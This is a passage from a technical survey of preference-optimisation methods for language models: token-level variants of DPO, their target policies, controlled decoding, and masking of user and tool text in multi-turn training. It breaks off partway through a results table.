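They consider an algorithm that sees only the total reward of each trajectory. It fits step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible, then treats the fitted rewards as if they were real. The danger is that errors at different steps cancel on the trajectories in the data but not on those of a new policy. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps and a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, they prove that the error in a policy's estimated total reward is at most of order

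$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\mathcal{R}|}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the new policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Earlier analyses used the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Standard algorithms that use the reward at every step also depend on $C$, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than supervision at every step, up to powers of $H$.

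The proof relies on different paths passing through the same state. When the data often visit a state, they combine many beginnings with many endings. If the fitted reward were too high on one beginning and too low on another, no single ending could correct both, and some totals would be wrong. A good fit therefore requires the accumulated error to be nearly the same on every path into the state, which makes the error almost a potential and nearly harmless.

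In text, only one path leads to each prefix, so beginnings and endings never mix in this way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token prefixes, $C$ essentially becomes the factor for whole trajectories, because the last state contains the entire response. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as probable, the response becomes about 14,000 times as probable, and $C$ is at least that large. The theorem still holds but loses its main advantage. The bound is more informative for problems such as robot control, where many paths lead to the same position.

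To keep the bound constant, $n$ also has to grow with $H^3$, so going from 10 steps to 100 requires up to 1,000 times as many trajectories. The bound is an upper limit, so the number actually needed may be lower.

The theorem also covers only data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that choose their own actions, and describes a problem that is fundamentally harder to learn from outcomes alone than from the reward of each step. With step rewards, existing algorithms solve it in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where $d$ measures the size of the problem and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. As in the argument for RTO, real feedback on each step lets a learner abandon a bad beginning without trying all of its endings. Rewards that an algorithm derives from outcomes can guide exploration in a similar way only after it has seen enough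 outcomes to estimate those rewards well.

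## Why do some token-level versions of DPO aim at a different policy?

Writing DPO in terms of tokens changes neither its loss nor the policy that minimises it, but some methods called token-level do change the loss. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) values a token by the reward that follows if the reference model writes the rest of the response. DPO's optimum is instead based on the trained model writing the rest. The two losses therefore lead to different policies, even with unlimited comparisons.

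### Leaving the rest to the reference model

The reference-policy value $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ is the earlier $Q^\mu(s,a)$ with the reference model as $\mu$, and $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ and $A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ are the matching prefix value and advantage. Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO), the method of Zeng and colleagues, starts from the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

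The prefixes come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded responses, so the policy's earlier choices have no effect on which prefixes it meets later. Each prefix is a separate problem with a single choice, and the closed form for such problems gives

$$\pi_{\text{T}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The soft-optimal policy has the same form with $Q^*$ in place of $Q_{\text{ref}}$. If the reward arrives at the end, both values are summaries of the rewards that the reference model's completions earn:

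$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y) \mid s,a\big], \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid s,a\big].$$

By Jensen's inequality, $Q^*$ is never below $Q_{\text{ref}}$. When the rewards vary little compared with $\beta$, the gap is about their variance divided by $2\beta$. The plain average, $Q_{\text{ref}}$, is the right value when someone chooses one token and the reference model writes the rest.

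In the four-response example, the average reward under the reference model is $\log 3 = 1.10$ after a first A and $\log 4 = 1.39$ after a first B. TDPO's target therefore favours B as the first token and gives A a probability of only 3/7, or 0.43, while the soft-optimal policy favours A with probability 0.56. The second token has the same probabilities under both policies because nothing follows it.

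TDPO's target achieves 1.472 on the KL-regularised objective, compared with the optimum of 1.504. Its average reward is 1.64, against 1.24 for the reference model and 1.71 for the soft-optimal policy. The loss is small here, but it depends strongly on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | First A, TDPO's target | First A, soft-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.493 | 0.494 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.556 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.999 |

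With a large $\beta$, the trained model has to stay close to the reference model, so it is nearly correct to assume that the reference model writes the rest of the response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the soft-optimal policy almost always writes AA and earns 2.20. TDPO's target policy usually starts with B and earns 1.43, because the reference model would choose a bad second token in half of the responses that start with A.

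Zeng and colleagues prove a guarantee of improvement, but they do not claim that their objective leads to the best policy for whole responses. Their approach draws on Trust Region Policy Optimization, an algorithm that improves a policy in limited steps. They show that if a policy's tokens have an average advantage of at least zero at every prefix, its expected reward is at least that of the reference model. TDPO's target meets this condition because copying the reference model would score zero at each prefix, and the target scores at least as much. The guarantee covers one step of improvement from the reference model. Reaching the optimum would require recomputing the values for the improved policy and continuing from there.

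### Where the extra KL terms come from

To learn from comparisons, TDPO has to express the reward through the policy, as DPO does. Solving the closed form for the value gives

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{T}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s),$$

with a different constant $Z(s)$ at each prefix. Two responses to a prompt soon have different prefixes, so these constants do not cancel between them. In the token-level derivation of DPO, they cancel within each response, because $V^*$ is both the normalising constant at a prefix and the value that the previous token leads to. With $Q_{\text{ref}}$, the constant at a prefix is $\beta \log Z(s)$, but the value that the previous token leads to is $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$, and the two differ.

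Zeng and colleagues remove the constants by subtracting from each equation its average over the reference model's next tokens:

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{T}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{T}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The last term is a forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's tokens, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. Because each prefix and token determine the next prefix, the advantages along a response add up to $r(x,y) - V_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Write $F_\theta(x,y)$ for the sum of the forward divergences at the prefixes of $y$, and $u$ for the difference between the two scaled log ratios in DPO's loss. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

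$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma(u - \delta), \qquad \delta = \beta F_\theta(x,y^l) - \beta F_\theta(x,y^w).$$

TDPO's first version minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(u - \delta)$. DPO's loss is the same without $\delta$.

With unlimited comparisons of all responses and a flexible policy, minimizing this loss does produce TDPO's target. Each token's score is its log ratio plus the forward divergence at its prefix. In a perfect fit, the scores in each response add up to its reward minus a constant. At every prefix, the scores also average zero when tokens are drawn from the reference model. Only the reference model's advantages satisfy both conditions.

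For AA and BA, the target's log ratios differ by 0.300 and $\delta$ is −0.511. The prediction therefore uses $0.300 + 0.511 = 0.811$, the true difference in reward. At DPO's optimum, $u$ alone is 0.811, so TDPO's formula, which also subtracts $\delta$, would predict that people prefer AA to BA 79% of the time instead of 69%. Training a perfectly fitted DPO model further with TDPO's loss would therefore move it away from DPO's optimum.

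The difference also amounts to a change in total reward. TDPO's target is the soft-optimal policy for a reward that subtracts $\beta$ times the forward divergence at each prefix after the prompt. In the example, the second token matters only after an A, so AA and AB each lose 0.511 and BA and BB lose nothing. The totals change by different amounts, so TDPO fails the equal-totals test.

### Summing forward KL along recorded responses

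The forward KL divergence between two distributions over responses also has a chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[F_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The forward divergence between the response distributions is the average of $F_\theta$ over responses sampled from the reference model. TDPO instead computes $F_\theta$ along two recorded responses, which people or other models may have written and which labelers have ranked as better and worse. For the soft-optimal policy in the example, $F_\theta$ is 0.517 along AA and AB and 0.006 along BA and BB. The forward divergence is the average over all four, 0.262, which differs from the value along any single response.

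The two sums also enter $\delta$ with opposite signs. If both responses came from the reference model and the labels were random, $\delta$ would average zero however far the trained model had moved from the reference. The first version of TDPO therefore lowers the forward divergence along rejected responses and raises it along preferred ones, but does not limit the total.

Zeng and colleagues noticed the second effect and did not want it, so they changed the loss. The second version replaces $\delta$ with

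$$\alpha\Big(\beta F_\theta(x,y^l) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\beta F_\theta(x,y^w)\big]\Big),$$

where the stop-gradient operator sg keeps the value of its argument but prevents training from changing the model through it. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 in most of their experiments, because higher values made the reward harder to optimise.

Without the stop-gradient, $\alpha$ would move the target between DPO's optimum at $\alpha = 0$ and TDPO's first target at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of a first A in the example would be 0.49. The stop-gradient changes the result again. Suppose the model already predicts every preference correctly, and people prefer the first response of a pair with probability $p$. The gradients of the log ratios then cancel on average, but the average update still contains

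$$-\alpha\beta\,p(1-p)\big[\nabla F_\theta(x,y^1) + \nabla F_\theta(x,y^2)\big].$$

This pulls the model back towards the reference model along both responses, most strongly where people are evenly divided. The second version therefore acts partly as a forward KL penalty, but only at the recorded prefixes. Its solution differs from both DPO's optimum and the policy from which Zeng and colleagues derived their method.

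### TDPO's results in 2024

Zeng and colleagues observed that, in a model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, the forward divergence grew much faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. The second version of TDPO kept the two divergences closer together. On the same task, both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at a given divergence.

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They measured accuracy against the preferred answers in the test set, and diversity by the entropy of 25 sampled responses per prompt.

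| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a forward KL constraint | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.33 | 4.915 |

The first version raised entropy by about half and left accuracy almost unchanged. The larger gain in accuracy came with the stop-gradient and the smaller weight, neither of which follows from the derivation. A forward KL constraint alone produced similar entropy but the lowest accuracy. The second version also had a higher win rate than DPO and PPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, as judged by GPT-4.

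A method with a different target can score better without contradicting the theory, possibly because training is incomplete. Under $Q^*$, a first A has a value of 1.61, which assumes that the trained model will then write a second A 90% of the time. If training raises that probability only to 60%, a first A is worth 1.30 after the KL penalty, less than the 1.39 for a first B. In that case, B, which TDPO favors, is the better choice for the partly trained model.

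Errors in the learned preferences are another possible reason to aim at a different policy. If the model has wrongly learned a reward of 1 for one worthless completion in a hundred, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ rises by only 0.01, but at $\beta = 0.1$ $Q^*$ rises by 0.54, as much as it would for an equally rare correct answer.

Benchmarks also don't measure the KL-regularised objective, and a method that keeps more variety may do better for that reason alone. At the same $\beta$, DPO and TDPO restrain the model to different degrees, so a comparison at a single setting can't show whether a better result comes from a better target or a more suitable amount of restraint. The film-review experiment is stronger here because it compared whole curves of reward against divergence.

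### Tests of guidance by average reward

Zhou and colleagues studied the difference between $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q^*$ more directly. Their steering method, Q♯, uses $Q^*$. The earlier controlled decoding (CD) method uses $Q_{\text{ref}}$ in the same formula, so its ideal policy is TDPO's target.

They construct a problem with two choices to show how this can fail. Going left always earns 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. The reference model picks the option worth 1 with probability 0.05, so it earns 0.05 on average after going right. As $\beta$ approaches zero, CD always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft-optimal policy goes right and earns 1 by taking the better option. If the reference model goes left half the time, then at $\beta = 0.1$ CD goes left 62% of the time and the soft-optimal policy does so 0.2% of the time.

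Unlike the odds in the earlier gamble, the 5% is the reference model's own habit, which training or steering can change.

Zhou and colleagues also use the example to argue that CD can diverge further from the reference model while getting less reward. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the reference model's probabilities of going left and right. They give limiting KL divergences of $\log(1/p_L)$ for CD and $\log(1/p_R)$ for the soft-optimal policy. The second expression omits the choice after going right, which adds $\log 20$, or about 3.0. With this term, CD has the larger divergence only if $p_L$ is less than one twentieth of $p_R$. CD can therefore still be worse on both counts, but in fewer cases than their stated result implies.

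For answers that are simply right or wrong, the formulas show why CD can move too far. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model reaches a correct answer after a given token. The two methods multiply the token's reference probability by

$$e^{p/\beta}\ \text{(CD)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\ \text{(soft-optimal)}.$$

Compared with the soft-optimal policy, CD favours the better token too strongly when success is likely and too weakly when it is rare. If two tokens have success rates of 90% and 50% and $\beta = 0.1$, the soft-optimal policy favours the first by a factor of 1.8, the ratio of the success rates, while CD favours it by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factors are 1.8 and nearly 3,000. With success rates of 2% and 1% and $\beta = 0.1$, the soft-optimal policy nearly doubles the odds of the better token, but CD raises them by only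 11%.

This fits what Zhou and colleagues observed on GSM8K. As they lowered $\beta$, CD diverged quickly from the reference model, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model. Q♯ was much less sensitive to $\beta$. In their main comparison, 1-billion-parameter value models steered two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. The accuracies are for one answer per problem.

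| Model and problems | Unsteered (%) | CD (%) | Q♯ (%) | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate than CD in every case, by 0.6 to 2.2 points, and its divergence was about a third to a half of CD's. The divergences are clearer evidence for the theory than the gains in accuracy, which are small. The methods as published also differ in more than their target. CD learns its values from a fixed dataset by minimizing squared error, while Q♯ predicts the distribution of rewards and collects new data as it goes.

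Those other choices affect accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues trained Q♯ with a squared-error loss, its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. A second round of data collection added about 1 point on each. Effects of this size could account for much of the difference in accuracy between Q♯ and CD.

The formulas also explain why CD matched Q♯ on the path-finding puzzle. After a correct first step, the model follows the path to the goal without mistakes, so the later reward hardly varies and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q^*$ are nearly equal.

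### A preference at every position

The newest of these methods adopts TDPO's target on purpose. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that earlier token-level methods still model preferences between whole responses and only spread the result over the tokens. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a separate Bradley–Terry preference at each position $t$:

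$$P\big(y^w_t \succ y^l_t \mid s^w_t, s^l_t\big) = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t, y^w_t) - S(s^l_t, y^l_t)\big).$$

The score $S$ is $Q_{\text{ref}}$ in the TBPO-Q variant and $A_{\text{ref}}$ in the TBPO-A variant. Nobody collects such token preferences, so training applies the whole-response label at each position, up to the length of the shorter response.

The two tokens follow different prefixes, so the normalising constants again do not cancel. TBPO corrects for this with a weight that depends on the prefixes and not on the tokens being compared. TBPO-Q trains a small additional network to estimate the constants, and TBPO-A estimates the forward KL divergence at each prefix. TBPO's loss belongs to a family based on Bregman divergences, which measure how far an estimated ratio is from the true one. The family includes a counterpart to DPO's logistic loss.

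Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough policy, TBPO recovers the solution of TDPO's per-prefix objective, so it doesn't keep DPO's optimum. They describe the resulting policy as optimal at every prefix, a property they say DPO leaves implicit. However, this policy is optimal at a prefix only if the reference model generates the rest of the response, whereas the soft-optimal policy is optimal at every prefix given that it generates the rest itself.

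The assumption about token preferences is hard to reconcile with ordinary labels. The derivation multiplies the preferences at every position to get the preference between two responses. Suppose two ten-token responses are equally good, with a preference of 0.5 at each position. Each response then wins with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, but the two probabilities should sum to 1 because one response has to win each comparison.

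Real labels also give slightly different probabilities at single positions than TBPO's model does. In the four-response example, the model gives a first A a probability of $\sigma(1.10 - 1.39) = 0.429$ of winning against a first B. If the reference model writes both responses and people compare them as wholes, the response that starts with A wins 69% of the time when it is AA and 20% when it is AB, or 44.6% on average. At $\beta = 1$, TBPO would fit this as the probability of a first A. The result is close to TDPO's 0.429 and still below one half, while the soft-optimal probability is 0.556. When the label for a whole response is applied to its first token, it reflects how good responses with that token are on average, so it leads towards $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and not $Q^*$.

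### Looking only at the immediate reward

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, derive their loss from an even narrower problem. They assume that a dense reward exists and that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. They first bound the best value for whole responses by the sum of the best values at each step, then take the prefixes from the dataset, as TDPO does. The policy at each prefix maximises the immediate reward minus the KL penalty, which gives

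$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Later rewards no longer appear in the solution, so it depends on how the reward is divided among the tokens. In the four-response example, if all the reward comes at the end, the first token has no reward and the probability of A stays at 0.5. Adding a reward of 1 when the first token is A, then subtracting it at the second token, raises that probability to 0.73. If the token rewards are the log ratios of the soft-optimal policy, the probability is the correct 0.556. All three divisions have the same soft-optimal policy.

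The final loss doesn't have this problem because a second step in the derivation undoes it. The comparison of two responses again contains a sum of $\beta \log Z(s)$ terms, which differ between the responses. Zhu and colleagues drop the sum, arguing that it doesn't depend on the policy and that the logistic function is increasing, so a change that improves the prediction with the terms also improves it without them.

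This is true of a single comparison. When many comparisons conflict, the terms determine how much weight each one gets, so dropping them changes the solution. In the basic case, dropping them improves it. When the reward comes at the end, keeping the terms would produce a policy that chooses A first half the time. Without them, the loss is exactly DPO's, and the policy chooses A first with the soft-optimal probability of 0.556.

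TGDPO then departs from DPO by weighting each token's log ratio. It first trains an ordinary DPO model and takes that model's implicit token rewards, $\hat r$. In the new loss, the weight is $1 + \alpha \hat r$ for tokens in the preferred response and $1 - \alpha \hat r$ for tokens in the rejected one. Tokens that the DPO model favours therefore count for more in the preferred response and for less in the rejected one.

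TGDPO keeps DPO's optimum when $\alpha = 0$, but generally not when $\alpha$ is positive, because the score of a response then depends on whether the response won. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a policy at DPO's optimum, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that AA beats BA and 0.35 that BA beats AA, which add up to more than 1. If all pairs are equally common and $\alpha$ is small, training from that point pushes the probabilities of a first A and of a second A after it, which DPO had already raised, above their soft-optimal values.

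Zhu and colleagues compared TGDPO with DPO on four combinations of models and preference data. TGDPO's win rate was higher by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, it was higher in three of the four combinations and 1.3 points lower in the fourth. They also trained a Llama 3 model until the loss stopped falling. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 then dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. However, TGDPO needs a finished DPO model before its own training can begin.

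### Training on selected tokens

Researchers can also use a DPO model to select which tokens to train on. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to assign rewards to the tokens of 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. In one dataset, about 36% of the tokens in preferred responses accounted for 80% of the reward. Their method, SePO, therefore trains only on the tokens that seem to matter most.

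SePO assumes that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. It trains a small model, called the oracle, with DPO and scores every token in the data by the oracle's log ratio. It keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores from each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores from each rejected response. It then trains a larger model using the average log-probabilities of the selected tokens, without a reference model, much as in SimPO.

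SePO's first stage keeps DPO's optimum because its oracle is an ordinary DPO model. The second stage does not, because its loss has no penalty for leaving the reference model, divides by length and leaves out most tokens. Which tokens it selects also depends on which response is preferred. If SePO kept one token per response in the four-response example, it would train on the second A of AA and the B of BA when AA is preferred to BA, and on the other two tokens when BA is preferred. As in TGDPO, no single score per response explains both outcomes.

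Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that oracles trained on a random part of the data underestimate the reward on average. The proof assumes that such oracles, averaged over all random samples, give the same probabilities as an oracle trained on all the data. Unbiased samples do not guarantee this, because the policy DPO learns is not a linear function of the data. In their experiments, training the oracle on less data did hurt. With an oracle trained on less than 40% of the data, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model ended up worse than before training.

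With the full data, a 1.1-billion-parameter oracle raised the Arena-Hard win rate of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 12.0% to 15.5%, compared with 13.5% for DPO and 14.7% for SimPO. SePO had the highest Arena-Hard win rate for all five models in the study. In mathematics and coding, however, it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the reasoning when training skips most tokens.

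Selecting tokens helped most when the data was poor. On an older dataset with weaker responses, DPO lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. Ignoring most of the tokens in a mediocre response can help, even though the resulting loss has no known connection to the best policy.

### How the methods compare in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues made the widest comparison, training two models with each method on the same preference data. The table gives averages over six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. TIS-DPO weights each token by its estimated importance, which requires first training two additional models. BPO uses the same family of losses as TBPO but compares whole responses.

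| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 | |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 1 h 52 min |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 | |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 | 5 h 40 min |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 2 h 29 min |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 2 h 38 min |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 2 h 52 min |

TBPO came first with both models, and its lead was largest on tasks that require reasoning. On Anthropic's dialogues, one of the judge models chose TBPO-A's answers over the dataset's preferred ones in 96% of 200 cases, compared with 90.5% for TDPO and 87.5% for DPO, although TBPO's answers were shorter. TBPO also had the best combination of three diversity measures. Fixing the prefix weight at 1, which removes the correction, lowered the Llama average to 68.37, still above TDPO's.

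TDPO's advantage over DPO looks less certain than it did in 2024. It was 1.7 points better than DPO with Llama but 0.9 points worse with Mistral. When Zhu and colleagues reran TDPO on their four combinations of models and data, its win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard were always within 1 point of DPO's.

The choice of $\beta$ makes all these rankings harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and for the token-level methods. When Zhu and colleagues lowered DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 for a Llama 3 model, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose 6.9 points to 41.7%. TGDPO's best result for the same model was only 2.2 points higher. DPO might therefore come closer to TBPO with a better $\beta$.

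A method's target also doesn't reliably predict its score. TDPO's first version and TBPO have the same target in theory, yet TBPO beat TDPO by about 2.5 points on both models. DPO and TDPO have different targets but often score nearly the same. BPO's results make it unlikely that TBPO's advantage comes from the Bregman loss alone. Part of it may come from cutting both responses in each pair to the length of the shorter one, since POET improved DPO's scores for one model by doing this without changing the loss. Testing the effect of the target would require training on $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q^*$ with the same data, estimator and range of $\beta$. The comparison of CD with Q♯ comes closest to such a test, and there the correct target mainly reduced how far the model had to move to reach a similar accuracy.

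## What changes when users or tools supply part of the text?

All the methods so far assume that the model writes everything after the prompt. But a chatbot's user replies during the conversation, and an agent (a model that acts through tools) reads search results or program output before it continues. The next prefix then contains text that the model didn't choose. Each of the model's turns can still be treated as one action or as a sequence of token-level actions, because only the model writes during a turn. A whole conversation can no longer be treated as one action, and DPO on whole conversations loses its guarantee.

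### Which randomness matters

A higher sampling temperature makes the choice of tokens more random but leaves the transitions deterministic. The tokens of hidden reasoning, which the model writes before its answer and the user never sees, are ordinary actions as long as the loss includes them. Inconsistent raters make the labels random, but they don't affect the transitions because they judge finished text.

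User replies make transitions random. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) treat each user message as sampled from a distribution that depends on the conversation so far.

A Python interpreter normally returns the same output for the same code. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that this holds for software tasks in general, so that every observation has probability 1. The assumption fails for programs that use random numbers or sometimes time out, and for search engines whose index changes.

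Even a fixed environment can be random given the text the model has seen. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train models on games such as twenty questions, where the secret word never changes during a game. If every game opens with the same prompt, the answer to "Is it an animal?" is random given the prefix, because the prefix doesn't determine the word.

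### DPO's identity with random transitions

The soft Bellman equations still make a token's scaled log ratio equal to $Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$. But $Q^*$ now contains the average value of the possible next states, so the reward of a token is

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

Adding this up over a trajectory gives

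$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(x) + \underbrace{\sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

The last sum is the same correction for luck that appears in the proof for a known reward, but with the opposite sign. This sum is positive when the environment's replies are better than expected.

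In the earlier choice between a safe payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1, $V^*(x)$ is 0.78 and the log ratio for gambling is −0.28. These add up to 0.5, the gamble's expected payment. Adding the luck term gives the actual payment, which is 5 for a win (luck of 4.5) and 0 for a loss (luck of −0.5).

Comparing two trajectories cancels the value of the prompt but not the luck. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derive this identity for turns instead of tokens. They also show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of the luck is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next states' values. For the gamble, the standard deviation is 1.5, so the bound is 6.

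Luck averages to zero over many trajectories, but it can still be harmful because the Bradley–Terry model applies the logistic function to each comparison before any averaging.

### Judging a gamble by its result

Suppose people see the result of each gamble, and their preferences between results follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards. Also suppose that the reference model gambles half the time, $\beta = 1$, and there are unlimited comparisons. The policy DPO learns depends on how it treats the text that announces the result.

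If DPO scores that text as though the model had written it, there are three possible responses. When the reference model gives the results their true probabilities, the safe payment has a reference probability of 0.5, a win 0.05 and a loss 0.45. DPO multiplies these by the exponentials of the rewards, which leads to gambling 85% of the time, the same answer as the trajectory model's.

The usual alternative is masking, which keeps the environment's text in the prefix but leaves its probability out of the loss. Winning and losing gambles then have the same score, so DPO can fit only how often a gamble beats the safe payment:

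$$0.1\,\sigma(5-1) + 0.9\,\sigma(0-1) = 0.34.$$

Masked DPO therefore chooses the gamble 34% of the time. The soft-optimal policy, which the causal model recovers, chooses it with probability $\sigma(0.5 - 1) = 0.38$. This policy applies the logistic function to the average reward, whereas masked DPO averages the logistic function over the results.

In the table, the risky option's payoffs vary, while the safe option's payoff is always 1. The last row uses the payoffs from Gleave and Toyer's RiskyPath example, without discounting.

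| Risky option | Average reward | Unmasked DPO | Masked DPO | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 5 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 50 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 1 or −100, equally likely | −49.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Masking removes the optimism about luck, but masked DPO still counts every win or loss equally, whatever its size. It therefore takes too few risks when the prize is large and too many when the possible loss is large. Increasing the prize from 5 to 50 hardly affects its behavior, and it still takes the shortcut in the last row a quarter of the time despite the risk of disaster.

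Masked DPO does worse with a smaller $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it takes the gamble with the prize of 50 only 0.14% of the time, while the soft-optimal policy nearly always takes it.

The error arises partly because people judge the gamble by its result. If they judged the decision to gamble only by its prospects, they would prefer it with probability 0.38, and masked DPO would be correct. This is the regret model of preferences, which no longer agrees with the total-reward model when chance affects the outcome. Rafailov and colleagues note that Contrastive Preference Learning, a method based on regret, works in general MDPs. They also suggest applying their own derivation to conversations and web-browsing agents, where its assumption of deterministic transitions can fail.

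### Masking in practice

Instructions for training language models now routinely include masking, which leaves text supplied by users or tools out of the loss. A table in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists the model's thoughts, tool calls and final answer as included in the loss, and tool results and retrieved passages as excluded. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents against a simulated user, keeps user messages and tool outputs in the history but excludes them from the loss.

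Masking is better justified in reinforcement learning than in DPO because the exact policy gradient contains no term for the environment's probabilities, so random outcomes only add noise. With an accurate gradient and a KL penalty, training on the gamble converges to 0.38 for the prize of 5 and to 0.98 for the prize of 50.

GRPO can lose this benefit because its usual form divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight attempts with one win, the winning attempt's advantage is about 2.6 whether the prize is 50 or 5,000. If the model starts by gambling half the time, the average update makes the gamble with a prize of 50 less likely, although it yields five times as much as the safe option. Without the division, the average update would make that gamble more likely.

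If a developer forgets to mask the tool's tokens, the policy gradient has an extra term that trains the model to predict whatever tool text came with high rewards. This can change the model's own choices because real networks, unlike a fully flexible model, share parameters between predicting a search result and deciding what to do next.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) measured the effect of masking on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that learns to search. The model averaged 36.07 on seven question-answering sets with masking and 34.53 without it. Masking improved the scores on five of the sets and left the other two unchanged. Without masking, the training reward dropped substantially. *Search-R1* (2025) also found that masking made training more stable and improved results for Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

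Xiong and colleagues tested masking in DPO. Their models solve math problems by writing Python code, reading its output and continuing for up to six rounds. In each of three iterations, they sampled 30 attempts per problem and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K and MATH problems solved.

| Model | Before DPO | Unmasked DPO | Masked DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
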